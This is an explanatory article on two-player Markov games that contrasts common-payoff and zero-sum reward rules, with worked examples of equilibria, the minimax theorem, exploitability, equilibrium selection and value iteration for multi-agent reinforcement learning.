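# Common-payoff and zero-sum Markov games for two players: formal models and consequences for learning

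## The formal model: one Markov game, two reward rules

A Markov game is a mathematical model of two or more decision makers in a shared environment, where each one's actions change the situation they all face next. Examples include two robots carrying a table through a doorway and two people playing chess. Game theorists, who usually call the model a "stochastic game", have studied it since 1953. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, began using it in the 1990s to describe several learners at once.

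The table carriers differ from the chess players in how they are rewarded. If both players always receive the same reward, the game is *common-payoff*. If one player's reward is always the negative of the other's, the game is *zero-sum*. The rest of the model can be identical, but the reward rule changes what it means to play well and how hard it is for a program to learn to do so.

### One player

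The model builds on the single-player case, called a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. At each step the player sees the current state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. The player then receives the reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

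The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, notes that $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that play continues after the current move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the game has a one in ten chance of ending after each move, so players have reason to score soon.

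A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* at a state is the total discounted reward that a player who follows it can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out a case small enough to check by hand. A corridor has three cells, and the player wants to reach the rightmost one. Entering it pays 1, and nothing pays anything after that. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the player in place, and $\gamma = 0.9$. For a player who always steps right, the value of the middle cell satisfies

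$$V(\text{middle}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V(\text{middle}),$$

which gives about 0.976. The unknown appears on both sides because a failed step puts the player back where they started, one discount later. The same reasoning gives the left cell a value of about 0.857. Always stepping right is the best policy here, and it involves no randomness. That is true of MDPs in general: some optimal policy always picks one definite action in each state. With a second player in the room this stops being true.

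### Two players

A two-player Markov game is the tuple

$$(S, A_1, A_2, P, R_1, R_2, \gamma).$$

Player 1 chooses from the action set $A_1$ and player 2 from $A_2$. Both see the state $s$ (an assumption that fails in most card games) and choose simultaneously. Their choices form a *joint action* $(a_1, a_2)$. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, and player $i$ receives $R_i(s, a_1, a_2)$. Garrido-Merchán compares this model with the MDP symbol by symbol, and the only differences are that it has a pair of actions and a pair of rewards instead of one of each.

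Several familiar models are special cases of a Markov game. If player 2 has only one action in every state, the game is an MDP. If there is only one state, it is a *matrix game*, a table with a row for each action of player 1 and a column for each action of player 2. A game with alternating turns is a Markov game in which only one player has a real choice in each state. But Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, point out that forcing simultaneous moves into turns gives an advantage to whoever goes second, because that player can react to a move they could not really have seen. This seriously distorts a model of a chase between two vehicles.

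Each player has a policy, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the two together form a *joint policy*. The value now carries both:

$$V_i^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_{1,t}, a_{2,t}) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

So there is no saying how good player 1's policy is until someone names player 2's. Another of Garrido-Merchán's examples makes this concrete. The game has two states, play alternates between them whatever anybody does, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 1's rewards are

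$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ in state 0,} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ in state 1.}$$

Suppose that in both states player 1 picks the first row with probability 0.8 and player 2 picks the first column with probability 0.25. Averaged over the four cells, player 1's reward is $-0.3$ per visit to state 0 and $1.75$ per visit to state 1. Player 1's values then satisfy $V_1(0) = -0.3 + 0.9\,V_1(1)$ and $V_1(1) = 1.75 + 0.9\,V_1(0)$, so $V_1(0) \approx 6.71$ and $V_1(1) \approx 7.79$. Player 2's values depend on a reward function that the example has not yet specified.

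### The reward rules

A Markov game is common-payoff if

$$R_1(s,a_1,a_2) = R_2(s,a_1,a_2) \quad \text{for every state and joint action,}$$

and zero-sum if

$$R_1(s,a_1,a_2) = -R_2(s,a_1,a_2) \quad \text{for every state and joint action.}$$

Any other pair of reward functions makes the game *general-sum*. Because a value is an expected discounted sum of rewards, the two players' values under any joint policy are equal in a common-payoff game and negatives of each other in a zero-sum game. In the two-state game, player 2's value from state 0 is 6.71 under the common-payoff rule and $-6.71$ under the zero-sum rule.

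The simplified football game in Littman's paper shows how little has to change besides the reward rule. It is played on a grid of four squares by five. A state records where the two players stand and which of them has the ball, which makes $20 \times 19 \times 2 = 760$ states. Each player can move in one of four directions or stand still. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and if they had the ball, they lose it to the other player. Player A scores by carrying the ball into the goal on the left, and player B by carrying it into the goal on the right. In Littman's game, a goal is worth 1 to the scorer and $-1$ to the other player, so losing the ball by running into the opponent is a mistake.

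Now suppose every goal, at either end, is worth 1 to both players. The grid, the moves and the transition probabilities stay the same. But if A has the ball near the right-hand goal and B is standing between A and the goal, walking into B becomes a pass.

Most situations lie somewhere between the two rules. A standard textbook case is a couple who would rather go to the cinema together than apart but disagree about the film. If they go together, the evening is worth 2 to the one who prefers the film and 1 to the other, and if they split up, it is worth 0 to both. The rewards in any two-player game can be split into a common part, $C = (R_1 + R_2)/2$, and an opposed part, $Z = (R_1 - R_2)/2$, so that $R_1 = C + Z$ and $R_2 = C - Z$. For the couple, $C$ is 1.5 and $Z$ is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the film, if they go together, and both are 0 if they split up. A game is common-payoff if $Z$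 is zero everywhere and zero-sum if $C$ is zero everywhere.

Some authors define *constant-sum* games, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same number. In a one-round game, subtracting half of that number from each payoff makes the sum zero without changing either player's preferences, so Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Pareto Optimality*, treat constant-sum and zero-sum games as the same thing. They also explain why the idea is suited to two-player games. With more players allowed, any game can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who does nothing and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero.

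The word "cooperative" can also mislead. *Cooperative game theory* is a separate subject that studies which coalitions people form, and how they divide the proceeds, when they can make binding agreements. In a common-payoff Markov game, the players make no such agreements. Each chooses a policy, and both want the same outcome because they share a reward.

### Where the models come from

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model for two players with opposed interests. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley assumed that play eventually ends with probability 1, an assumption that *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later removed. The modern discount factor, interpreted as the probability that play continues, comes from Shapley's assumption.

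Littman brought Markov games to reinforcement learning in 1994 to extend the MDP to a second agent. The work was motivated by a video game called "sumo", in which a player needs some random behaviour to fake out the opponent. The learning methods of the time could not handle it. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls learning later that Markov games had been introduced as stochastic games in 1953, before MDPs (1957), so MDPs are a restricted version of an older, more general model. Littman also regrets not having used the older name.

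The 1994 paper covers only the two-player zero-sum case, and Littman conceded there that this leaves out cooperation. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier (1996) studied the opposite case, Markov games in which all the agents share one utility function. Boutilier called these "multiagent Markov decision processes" and examined how separate agents can coordinate their policies, either by learning to or by following a convention imposed on them.

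### Two games with a single state

Two small games illustrate most of the reward rule's effects. Each game has one state and two players with two actions each. Each cell lists player 1's reward, then player 2's.

In **matching pennies**, both players show a coin. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they do not.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

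In the **side-of-the-road game**, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Both get 1 if they pick the same side and 0 otherwise.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two games differ only in player 2's preferences. Player 1 wants to match in both, and doubling player 1's road payoffs in the second table and subtracting 1 gives player 1's payoffs in the first.

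A *best response* is a policy that earns a player the most against a fixed policy of the other player. If the other driver goes left 70% of the time, driving left earns 0.7 on average and driving right earns 0.3, so the best response is to drive left every time. If player 2 shows heads 70% of the time in matching pennies, player 1's best response is to show heads every time, which earns 0.4 on average. The two games differ in player 2's best response. If player 1 usually drives left, player 2 should also drive left, but if player 1 usually shows heads, player 2 should show tails. There is always a best response that doesn't randomize, because mixing two actions only averages their payoffs.

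With more than one state, finding a best response takes more work, but it is familiar work. Fix player 2's policy, and player 1 is back in an ordinary MDP, whose transition probabilities average over what player 2 might do:

$$P'(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2).$$

The rewards average in the same way, and Garrido-Merchán proves that the optimal policies of this MDP are exactly player 1's best responses. The result holds only while player 2's policy stays fixed, and that policy changes if player 2 is also learning.

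In the two-state game, player 1's value depends heavily on player 2's objective. Suppose player 1 keeps the earlier policy, with 80% on the first row, and player 2 switches to a best response. If the game is zero-sum, player 2 picks the second column in state 0 and the first column in state 1, and player 1's value from state 0 drops from 6.71 to about $-1.26$. If the game is common-payoff, player 2 picks the opposite column in each state, and the value rises to about 13.58.

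A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In matching pennies, no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. From heads-heads, player 2 would switch to tails, player 1 would follow, player 2 would switch back to heads, and player 1 would follow again, returning them to heads-heads. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads and tails with equal probability, because if either favoured one side, the other could exploit it. This equilibrium is worth 0 to each player.

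The side-of-the-road game has three equilibria: both drivers go left, both go right, or each flips a coin. The first two are worth 1. The third is worth an average of 0.5, because the drivers crash half the time. Neither driver can do better by changing alone, since the other is still equally likely to be on either side. Coin-flipping is the worst of the three equilibria here, but it is the only equilibrium in matching pennies.

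*Self-play* means training an agent by having it play with or against copies of itself. Littman's football experiments included an early version, in which a learner trained against another of identical design with separate tables. Other learners in the experiments trained against an opponent that moved at random. Self-play is convenient because it needs no outside opponent or partner, but its scores are easy to misread. Garrido-Merchán warns that the return from self-play is a property of the pair of policies and gives no information about either policy separately.

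In a zero-sum game, the two copies' rewards add up to 0 however well or badly they play, so the total doesn't show how well they are doing. In a common-payoff game, the score does track how well the pair is doing. Two copies learning the side-of-the-road game may start out colliding, happen to match on left, and then stay there with a perfect score of 1. Another training run can just as easily settle on right, with the same score.

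## What counts as solving each kind of game

In a Markov decision process, a solution is a policy with the highest possible value. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, conclude that an optimal policy for one player alone has no meaning once there is a second player. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium instead, and Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. In a zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so finding one is enough to determine it. In a common-payoff game, the players can be in equilibrium and still do badly, even though they want the same thing.

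### The value of a zero-sum game

Suppose that player 1 in matching pennies must announce the probability $p$ of showing heads, but not the coin that will actually be shown, before player 2 picks a reply. Player 1's expected payoff is $2p-1$ if player 2 shows heads and $1-2p$ if player 2 shows tails. Player 2 will choose whichever is lower, which leaves player 1 with $-|2p-1|$. The best announcement is therefore $p = 1/2$, with an expected payoff of 0, and announcing a definite coin loses every time.

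Now fix a starting state in any zero-sum Markov game, and write $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for player 1's value there. If player 1 announces first, the most that player 1 can secure is $\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u$. If player 2 announces first, player 1 gets $\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u$. Replying is never worse than announcing, so the max-min cannot exceed the min-max. The *minimax theorem* is the much less obvious fact that they are equal:

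$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; v.$$

The number $v$ is the *minimax value* of the game. In matching pennies it is 0. If the players could not randomise, the max-min would be −1 and the min-max would be 1, so the theorem would not hold.

John von Neumann proved the theorem for matrix games in 1928. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a shorter proof that starts from the existence of an equilibrium, which Nash established only later. Let $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ be an equilibrium. Player 2's policy is a best response, and in a zero-sum game a best response by player 2 pushes player 1's payoff as low as it will go. So

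$$u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2) \;\ge\; u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi_2,$$

and player 1 can secure at least $u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ by playing $\pi_1^*$. By the same reasoning with the roles swapped, player 2 can hold player 1 to that amount by playing $\pi_2^*$. The max-min is therefore at least $u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ and the min-max is at most $u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$. Since the max-min cannot exceed the min-max, both equal $u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$.

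This argument also works for Markov games, once an equilibrium is shown to exist. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, point out that the matrix-game theorem does not carry over directly. The expected payoff in a matrix game is linear in each player's probabilities, whereas in a Markov game player 1's probabilities in a state also affect how often play returns to that state, so the same probability can enter the value many times. Shapley (1953) avoided this problem by solving the game one state at a time, as the next section describes. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, add that games with alternating turns, such as Go, have equilibria without randomness, just as MDPs have optimal policies without randomness. Only one player acts at each step, so neither needs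 to randomize to guard against a simultaneous move.

### What the guarantee is worth

By the inequality in the proof, a player who uses an equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game earns at least the minimax value on average against *any* opponent, including one who knows the policy in advance. This guarantee is the main practical advantage of such an equilibrium.

Garrido-Merchán calculates that the zero-sum version of the two-state game from the previous section has a minimax value of about 4.74 from state 0. Player 1 can guarantee this by choosing each row half the time in both states. The policy used earlier, with 80% on the first row, earned 6.71 against one particular opponent but −1.26 against player 2's best response. Its *exploitability*, meaning how far its payoff against a best response falls below the minimax value, is 4.74 + 1.26 = 6.

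A policy with a guarantee against every opponent can win only modestly against a weak one. The opponent who conceded 6.71 chose the first column a quarter of the time in both states. A player 1 who knew this would always pick the second row in state 0 and the first row in state 1, and would earn about 13.29. The equilibrium policy earns 4.74 against this opponent, as it does against every other, because both columns give player 1 the same average payoff when player 1 mixes the rows equally. But if player 2 notices the tailored policy and always picks the first column, player 1's value falls to about −5.26.

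An equilibrium policy can benefit from an opponent's mistakes, getting more than the minimax value whenever the opponent's policy is not a best response to it. A chess player who plays perfectly from every position will beat an opponent who makes a losing blunder, without having any model of that opponent. But such a player won't set traps or steer towards positions that a particular opponent handles badly.

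### Why zero-sum equilibria fit together

A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but it makes no difference which one a player has in mind. Let $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ both be equilibria. Then

$$u(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;\ge\; u(\sigma_1,\pi_2) \;\ge\; u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

The left inequality holds because $\pi_1$ is player 1's best response to $\pi_2$, and the right one because $\sigma_2$ is player 2's best response to $\sigma_1$. Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality between $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and $u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$, so they are equal. Both equal $v$, and so does $u(\sigma_1,\pi_2)$, which lies between them.

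The pair $(\sigma_1,\pi_2)$ is therefore also an equilibrium. It gives player 1 exactly $v$, and neither player gains by deviating, because player 1 cannot earn more than $v$ against $\pi_2$ and player 2 cannot hold $\sigma_1$ below $v$. Nash called this property *interchangeability* and reserved the word "solvable" for games that have it, which include all two-player zero-sum games.

Suppose one programmer computes an equilibrium of chess and keeps only White's policy, while another independently computes a different equilibrium and keeps only Black's. The two policies still form an equilibrium because chess is zero-sum. In a common-payoff game, teammates' policies taken from different equilibria may not form one.

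### The best joint policy of a team

In a common-payoff game, let $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the value that both players receive. A best joint policy maximizes $u$, and it is always an equilibrium. If either player could gain by changing policy alone, the change would raise $u$, so the original joint policy would not have been the best.

In a common-payoff game where both players see the state, some optimal joint policy is deterministic. A single controller choosing both players' actions would face an ordinary MDP whose actions are the game's joint actions, and an MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state. Each player can then carry out their own part of this policy.

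This last step would not work for every plan the controller might adopt. In the side-of-the-road game, the controller could toss one coin to send both drivers left or both right, and they would never crash. If each driver tossed their own coin, they would crash half the time. A deterministic policy for the controller always splits into two independent policies, but Garrido-Merchán notes that, in general, an optimal one need not.

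Randomising protects a player in matching pennies, but it doesn't help a team that can see the state, and on the road it can cause a crash. If the players randomise separately in a one-round game, their expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards in the table, which can't exceed the highest one.

### Worse equilibria

In a common-payoff game, the best joint policy is an equilibrium, but other equilibria can be worse. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet but forgot to say where. Each gets 10 if they meet at the park, 6 if they meet at the station, and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at the station is still an equilibrium, because a friend who went to the park alone would get 0 instead of 6.

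| | Park | Station |
|---|---|---|
| **Park** | 10 | 0 |
| **Station** | 0 | 6 |

It is an equilibrium for both friends to go to the park, and another for both to go to the station. A friend who expects the other at the station gets 6 by going there and 0 by going to the park alone, so neither has a reason to change.

The third equilibrium is mixed. A friend will randomise only if both places give the same expected reward, so if the other goes to the park with probability $q$, then $10q = 6(1-q)$, which gives $q = 3/8$. The expected reward is $10 \times 3/8 = 3.75$. The friends choose the park, the better place, less often than the other one, because if either went there more often than this, the other would do best to go there every time. They miss each other about 47% of the time.

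Here is what the friends earn if each follows one half of some equilibrium, not necessarily the same one:

| | Always park | Always station | Park with probability 3/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always park** | 10 | 0 | 3.75 |
| **Always station** | 0 | 6 | 3.75 |
| **Park with probability 3/8** | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

In a zero-sum game, every cell of such a table would be an equilibrium and contain the same number. Here only the diagonal cells are equilibria.

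The gap between a bad equilibrium and the best outcome has no limit. If meeting at the park were worth 1,000, both going to the station would still be an equilibrium, since going to the park alone would still be worth 0. In one of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if each takes a particular action and 0 otherwise, as if a safe needed two people to turn their keys at once. It is an equilibrium for neither to turn a key, because one key alone does nothing. Nash described this equilibrium as unstable. If there is any chance that the other person will turn their key, turning one's own is better.

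Two optimal solutions can fail when each player follows a different one. If drivers get 1 each when both keep left or both keep right, either plan is optimal, but a driver following the first will crash into a driver following the second. Nash's 1951 paper includes a harsher version as an example of an unsolvable game, in which both players get 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't.

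A standard test of efficiency is *Pareto optimality*, which an outcome satisfies if no change would make one player better off without making another worse off. Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe that every joint policy in a zero-sum game passes this test, since one player's gain is always the other's loss. The test therefore can't help opponents choose between policies, but it is useful to a team because only the best joint policies pass in a common-payoff game. Equilibrium determines the value of a zero-sum game, whereas the equilibria of a common-payoff game can differ widely in value.

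### Equilibrium selection

*Equilibrium selection* is the problem of which of several equilibria the players end up at. Both friends can see that meeting at the park is worth more than meeting at the station, but going to the park is the better choice only if the other friend will go there with probability above 3/8. If they have met at the station every week for a year, that probability may well be lower, and a friend who goes to the park will probably be there alone.

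Caution can lead players away from the best equilibrium in other ways. In a shared-reward game that Garrido-Merchán works through, each player has three actions, and both players receive 10, 6 or 4 when they choose the same one. If one chooses the 10-action and the other the 6-action, both receive −20, while a mismatch involving the 4-action gives both 0. Against a partner who is equally likely to choose each action, the 10-action earns −3.33 on average, the 6-action −4.67 and the 4-action 1.33. A player who is unsure of the partner will therefore choose the 4-action, which leads to the worst of the three matches. The section on separate learners covers whether learning programs do the same.

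In the driving game, comparing payoffs doesn't help the drivers choose a side, because left and right are worth the same. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries. Swapping the names "left" and "right" changes nothing in this game, and the only equilibrium that treats both sides alike has each driver toss a coin. Two drivers who reasoned only from the payoff table and refused to favour one side arbitrarily would therefore end up in the worst of the three equilibria. They need a *convention*, an arbitrary but mutually consistent way of acting that works only if the partner follows it too, and countries have passed laws to supply one.

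### Treating a partner as an adversary

A designer could try to avoid the selection problem by giving each player the policy with the best worst-case guarantee, as in the zero-sum solution. Every player in every game has such a policy. Shoham and Leyton-Brown call it a sensible choice for a conservative player, because it requires no assumptions about the other players.

For the two friends, going to the park with probability $p$ guarantees an average payoff of the smaller of $10p$ and $6(1-p)$. The guarantee is largest at $p = 3/8$, where it is 3.75. This policy is the same as in the mixed equilibrium, and it earns 3.75 on average with every partner, even one who always goes to the park, with whom always going too would earn 10. In Nash's game with the −10 penalty, the worst-case policy is to toss a coin, which earns −4.5 on average, although matching on either action would earn 1.

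The guarantee assumes a worst-case partner who works out where the friend is least likely to be and goes there on purpose. An opponent in a zero-sum game has every reason to do this, but a partner in a common-payoff game would be giving up their own reward. If a partner is confused or badly trained, a guaranteed minimum of 3.75 may be better than nothing, but it comes from planning for a partner who does harm on purpose, which is a strange way to prepare for one who makes mistakes.

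Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrate the drawback of worst-case play with a game in which only player 1's payoffs matter. The top row gives 100 or slightly less than 1, depending on the column, and the bottom row gives 2 or 1. A worst-case player chooses the bottom row, giving up a possible 98 to avoid losing a tiny fraction of a point. They suggest *minimax regret* as an alternative for a player who faces someone unpredictable but not malicious. The player picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best response is smallest, which here is the top row. For the two friends, going to the park risks a shortfall of 6 and going to the station risks 10, so this rule selects the park. For the drivers, both sides of the road risk a shortfall of 1, so the rule doesn't help them choose.

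### What a learner can aim at

A program that learns a zero-sum game has a target that belongs to its own policy. Exploitability depends on that policy and the rules of the game, but not on any particular opponent. To measure it, a programmer freezes the policy and solves the MDP that the opponent then faces. Bai and Jin, and later Liu and colleagues, score a pair of learned policies $(\hat\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)$ by adding up the two players' exploitabilities:

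$$\Big[\max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1,\hat\pi_2) - v\Big] + \Big[v - \min_{\pi_2} u(\hat\pi_1,\pi_2)\Big].$$

The minimax value $v$ cancels, so the programmer can compute the total without knowing $v$. The total is zero exactly when the two policies form an equilibrium. If it is 0.01, player 1's policy earns at least $v - 0.01$ against every opponent.

A team learner has no such number. The policy "always go to the park" is worth 10 with one partner and 0 with another. If the same programmer trains both players and always deploys them together, this hardly matters, because the goal is a high score for the pair. But if the partner was trained separately or is a person, the learner's goal depends on what that partner will do, which the reward function doesn't specify.

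Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends exploitability as the test for zero-sum games and *cross-play*, which means pairing agents from separate training runs, as the test for teams that act separately. In the side-of-the-road game, a run that settles on left and a run that settles on right both end with a perfect score, so their average is also perfect. But an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0.

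## Computing and learning state values in each game

*Value iteration* is the standard way to solve an MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are known. A program starts with a guess at the value of every state and uses these guesses to estimate the value of each action. It then replaces each state's value with that of its best action, and repeats. With two players, "best action" no longer has one obvious meaning, and what replaces it depends on whether the game is common-payoff or zero-sum.

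### A table for every state

Let $V$ be the current guesses and $R$ player 1's reward function. For each state $s$, the program builds a table with a row for each action of player 1 and a column for each action of player 2:

$$Q_V(s,a_1,a_2) = R(s,a_1,a_2) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1,a_2)\, V(s').$$

Each cell of the table contains the immediate reward for a joint action plus the discounted value of the next state. Sorin, in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, describes this as playing the game once and adding the value of the new state to the payoff. The table is then an ordinary matrix game, because its entries already include the value of future play.

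In a common-payoff game, the new value of $s$ is the largest number in the table:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a_1,a_2} Q_V(s,a_1,a_2).$$

In a zero-sum game, it is the table's minimax value:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{p}\, \min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} p(a_1)\, Q_V(s,a_1,a_2),$$

where $p$ ranges over the probability distributions on player 1's actions. Game theorists call the second update *Shapley's operator*, after Shapley's 1953 paper.

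The common-payoff update is ordinary value iteration for the single controller's joint-action MDP, which has $|A_1| \times |A_2|$ actions in each state. If both players in the football game shared a reward, this MDP would have 25 actions in each of 760 states, or 19,000 cells. The zero-sum version has the same number of cells but needs more computation at each state. Each update has to find the probabilities $p$ that guarantee the largest payoff $v$ against every column. This is a *linear program*, the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Littman notes that games with alternating turns avoid this step, because the update can take the minimum over the opponent's actions and then the maximum over the player's own, without computing probabilities.

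### Two states under both rules

Consider a game with states A and B that alternate whatever the players do, with $\gamma = 0.5$. State B always pays 2. In state A, player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and the reward is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the players share the reward, they should both take their first action in A and collect 3. The values then satisfy $V(A) = 3 + 0.5\,V(B)$ and $V(B) = 2 + 0.5\,V(A)$, so $V(A) \approx 5.33$ and $V(B) \approx 4.67$.

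Now suppose these are player 1's rewards in a zero-sum game. If player 1 picks the first row with probability $p$, the average reward in A is $3p$ against the first column and $1-p$ against the second. Player 1 maximizes the smaller of the two by making them equal, at $p = 1/4$, where both are 0.75. So $V(A) = 0.75 + 0.5\,V(B)$. The equation for B stays the same, which gives $V(A) \approx 2.33$ and $V(B) \approx 3.17$. Player 1 mostly avoids the row containing the 3 because, if player 1 chose it more often, player 2 would always choose the second column.

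Value iteration gets to the same numbers without solving any equations. Starting from zero, the first few sweeps look like this:

| Sweep | A, shared reward | B, shared reward | A, zero-sum | B, zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 4 | 1.94 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.38 | 2.19 | 2.97 |
| Limit | 5.33 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 3.17 |

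In this game, future rewards add the same amount to every cell of A's table, so they don't affect how the players should choose. They can affect the choice if the next state depends on the players' actions. Suppose the joint action with payoff 3 also keeps play in A, while every other joint action still leads to B. A team would then stay in A forever, and $V(A)$ would rise from 5.33 to 6. In the zero-sum game, $V(A)$ would fall slightly to 2.29, since player 1 would rather be in B, and player 1's probability of choosing the first row would rise to 0.28.

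The exact zero-sum value in this variant is $(2\sqrt{109} - 14)/3$, which is irrational even though every number in the game's description is rational. In MDPs and matrix games, rational inputs always give rational values. A program that uses only ordinary arithmetic and linear programming therefore can't compute the value of such a game exactly, though it can approximate it to any precision.

### Why the sweeps converge

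In the zero-sum columns, the larger of the two states' errors falls from 3.17 to 1.58, 0.79, 0.40 and 0.20. It halves with every sweep because $\gamma$ is 0.5. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

Take two sets of guesses, $V$ and $W$, that differ by at most $\delta$ in any state. The rewards in the two tables are identical, and the discounted future differs by at most $\gamma\delta$, so corresponding cells differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. Now suppose that nobody raises any cell of a table by more than $c$. The largest cell cannot rise by more than $c$, and neither can the minimax value, since whatever player 1 does, the average payoff against each column rises by at most $c$. The same holds for lowering cells. The new guesses therefore differ by at most $\gamma\delta$ in any state:

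$$\max_s |TV(s) - TW(s)| \;\le\; \gamma \max_s |V(s) - W(s)|,$$

where $T$ stands for one sweep under either reward rule. Mathematicians call such a map a *contraction*. It has exactly one fixed point, meaning one set of values that a sweep leaves unchanged, and repeated sweeps approach it from any starting guess. The inequality also gives a stopping rule. If the last sweep changed no state's value by more than $d$, the remaining error is at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$.

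The fixed point $V$ of Shapley's operator is the minimax value of the whole Markov game. Suppose player 1 always uses the optimal mix from the current state's table. This policy would guarantee $V(s)$ from the starting state $s$ if play stopped after $n$ steps and player 1 then received the fixed-point value of the state reached. The real game continues, but everything after step $n$ is discounted by $\gamma^n$, so the difference vanishes as $n$ grows. By the same reasoning, player 2 can hold player 1 to $V(s)$. The two policies therefore form an equilibrium, which completes the proof of the minimax theorem for Markov games.

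This argument fails without discounting. Littman mentions that some undiscounted games have no optimal policy, because it is always better to put off a risky action a little longer. The games still have a value in a weaker sense. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, credit Mertens and Neyman with proving in 1982 that zero-sum stochastic games have a robust long-run value, which is the limit of the discounted values. The discounted values must be multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to keep this limit finite, which turns them into an average reward per step. In the two-state game, this average is 1.375 for player 1, halfway between 0.75 and 2.

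### What the joint-action MDP omits

Value iteration on the joint-action MDP computes the highest value a team can reach, but the players can't always work out from the result how to reach it.

If the 1 in state A is changed to a 3, the players earn 3 whenever their choices match. The sweeps converge to the same values as before, 5.33 and 4.67, but A's table now has two best cells. If player 1 aims for the first and player 2 for the second, they earn nothing in A, and its value to them is only 1.33, even though both computed the values correctly. Garrido-Merchán describes the reduction to an MDP as correct for a central planner and "silently false" for independent learners, because it preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which optimal joint action each player will pick.

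A shared tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first best cell in reading order, would be enough here if the players numbered their actions in the same way and agreed on which cells are tied. Agreeing on ties is harder if each player has estimated the values from separate, noisy experience. One player might estimate two tied cells at 2.99 and 3.01, and the other at 3.01 and 2.99. Neither then sees a tie, so the rule doesn't apply and they choose different cells. Wang and Sandholm (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, treat identifying the game and learning to play it as interrelated problems. Their method, optimal adaptive learning, was the first to converge with probability 1 to an optimal equilibrium in any common-payoff Markov game.

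### Value iteration over equilibria

A single procedure for both kinds of game could compute a Nash equilibrium of the table at each state and use that equilibrium's value as $V(s)$. In a zero-sum game this is again Shapley's operator, since all equilibria of a table have the same value. In a common-payoff game it need not be a contraction, because different equilibria can have different values (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, 2026).

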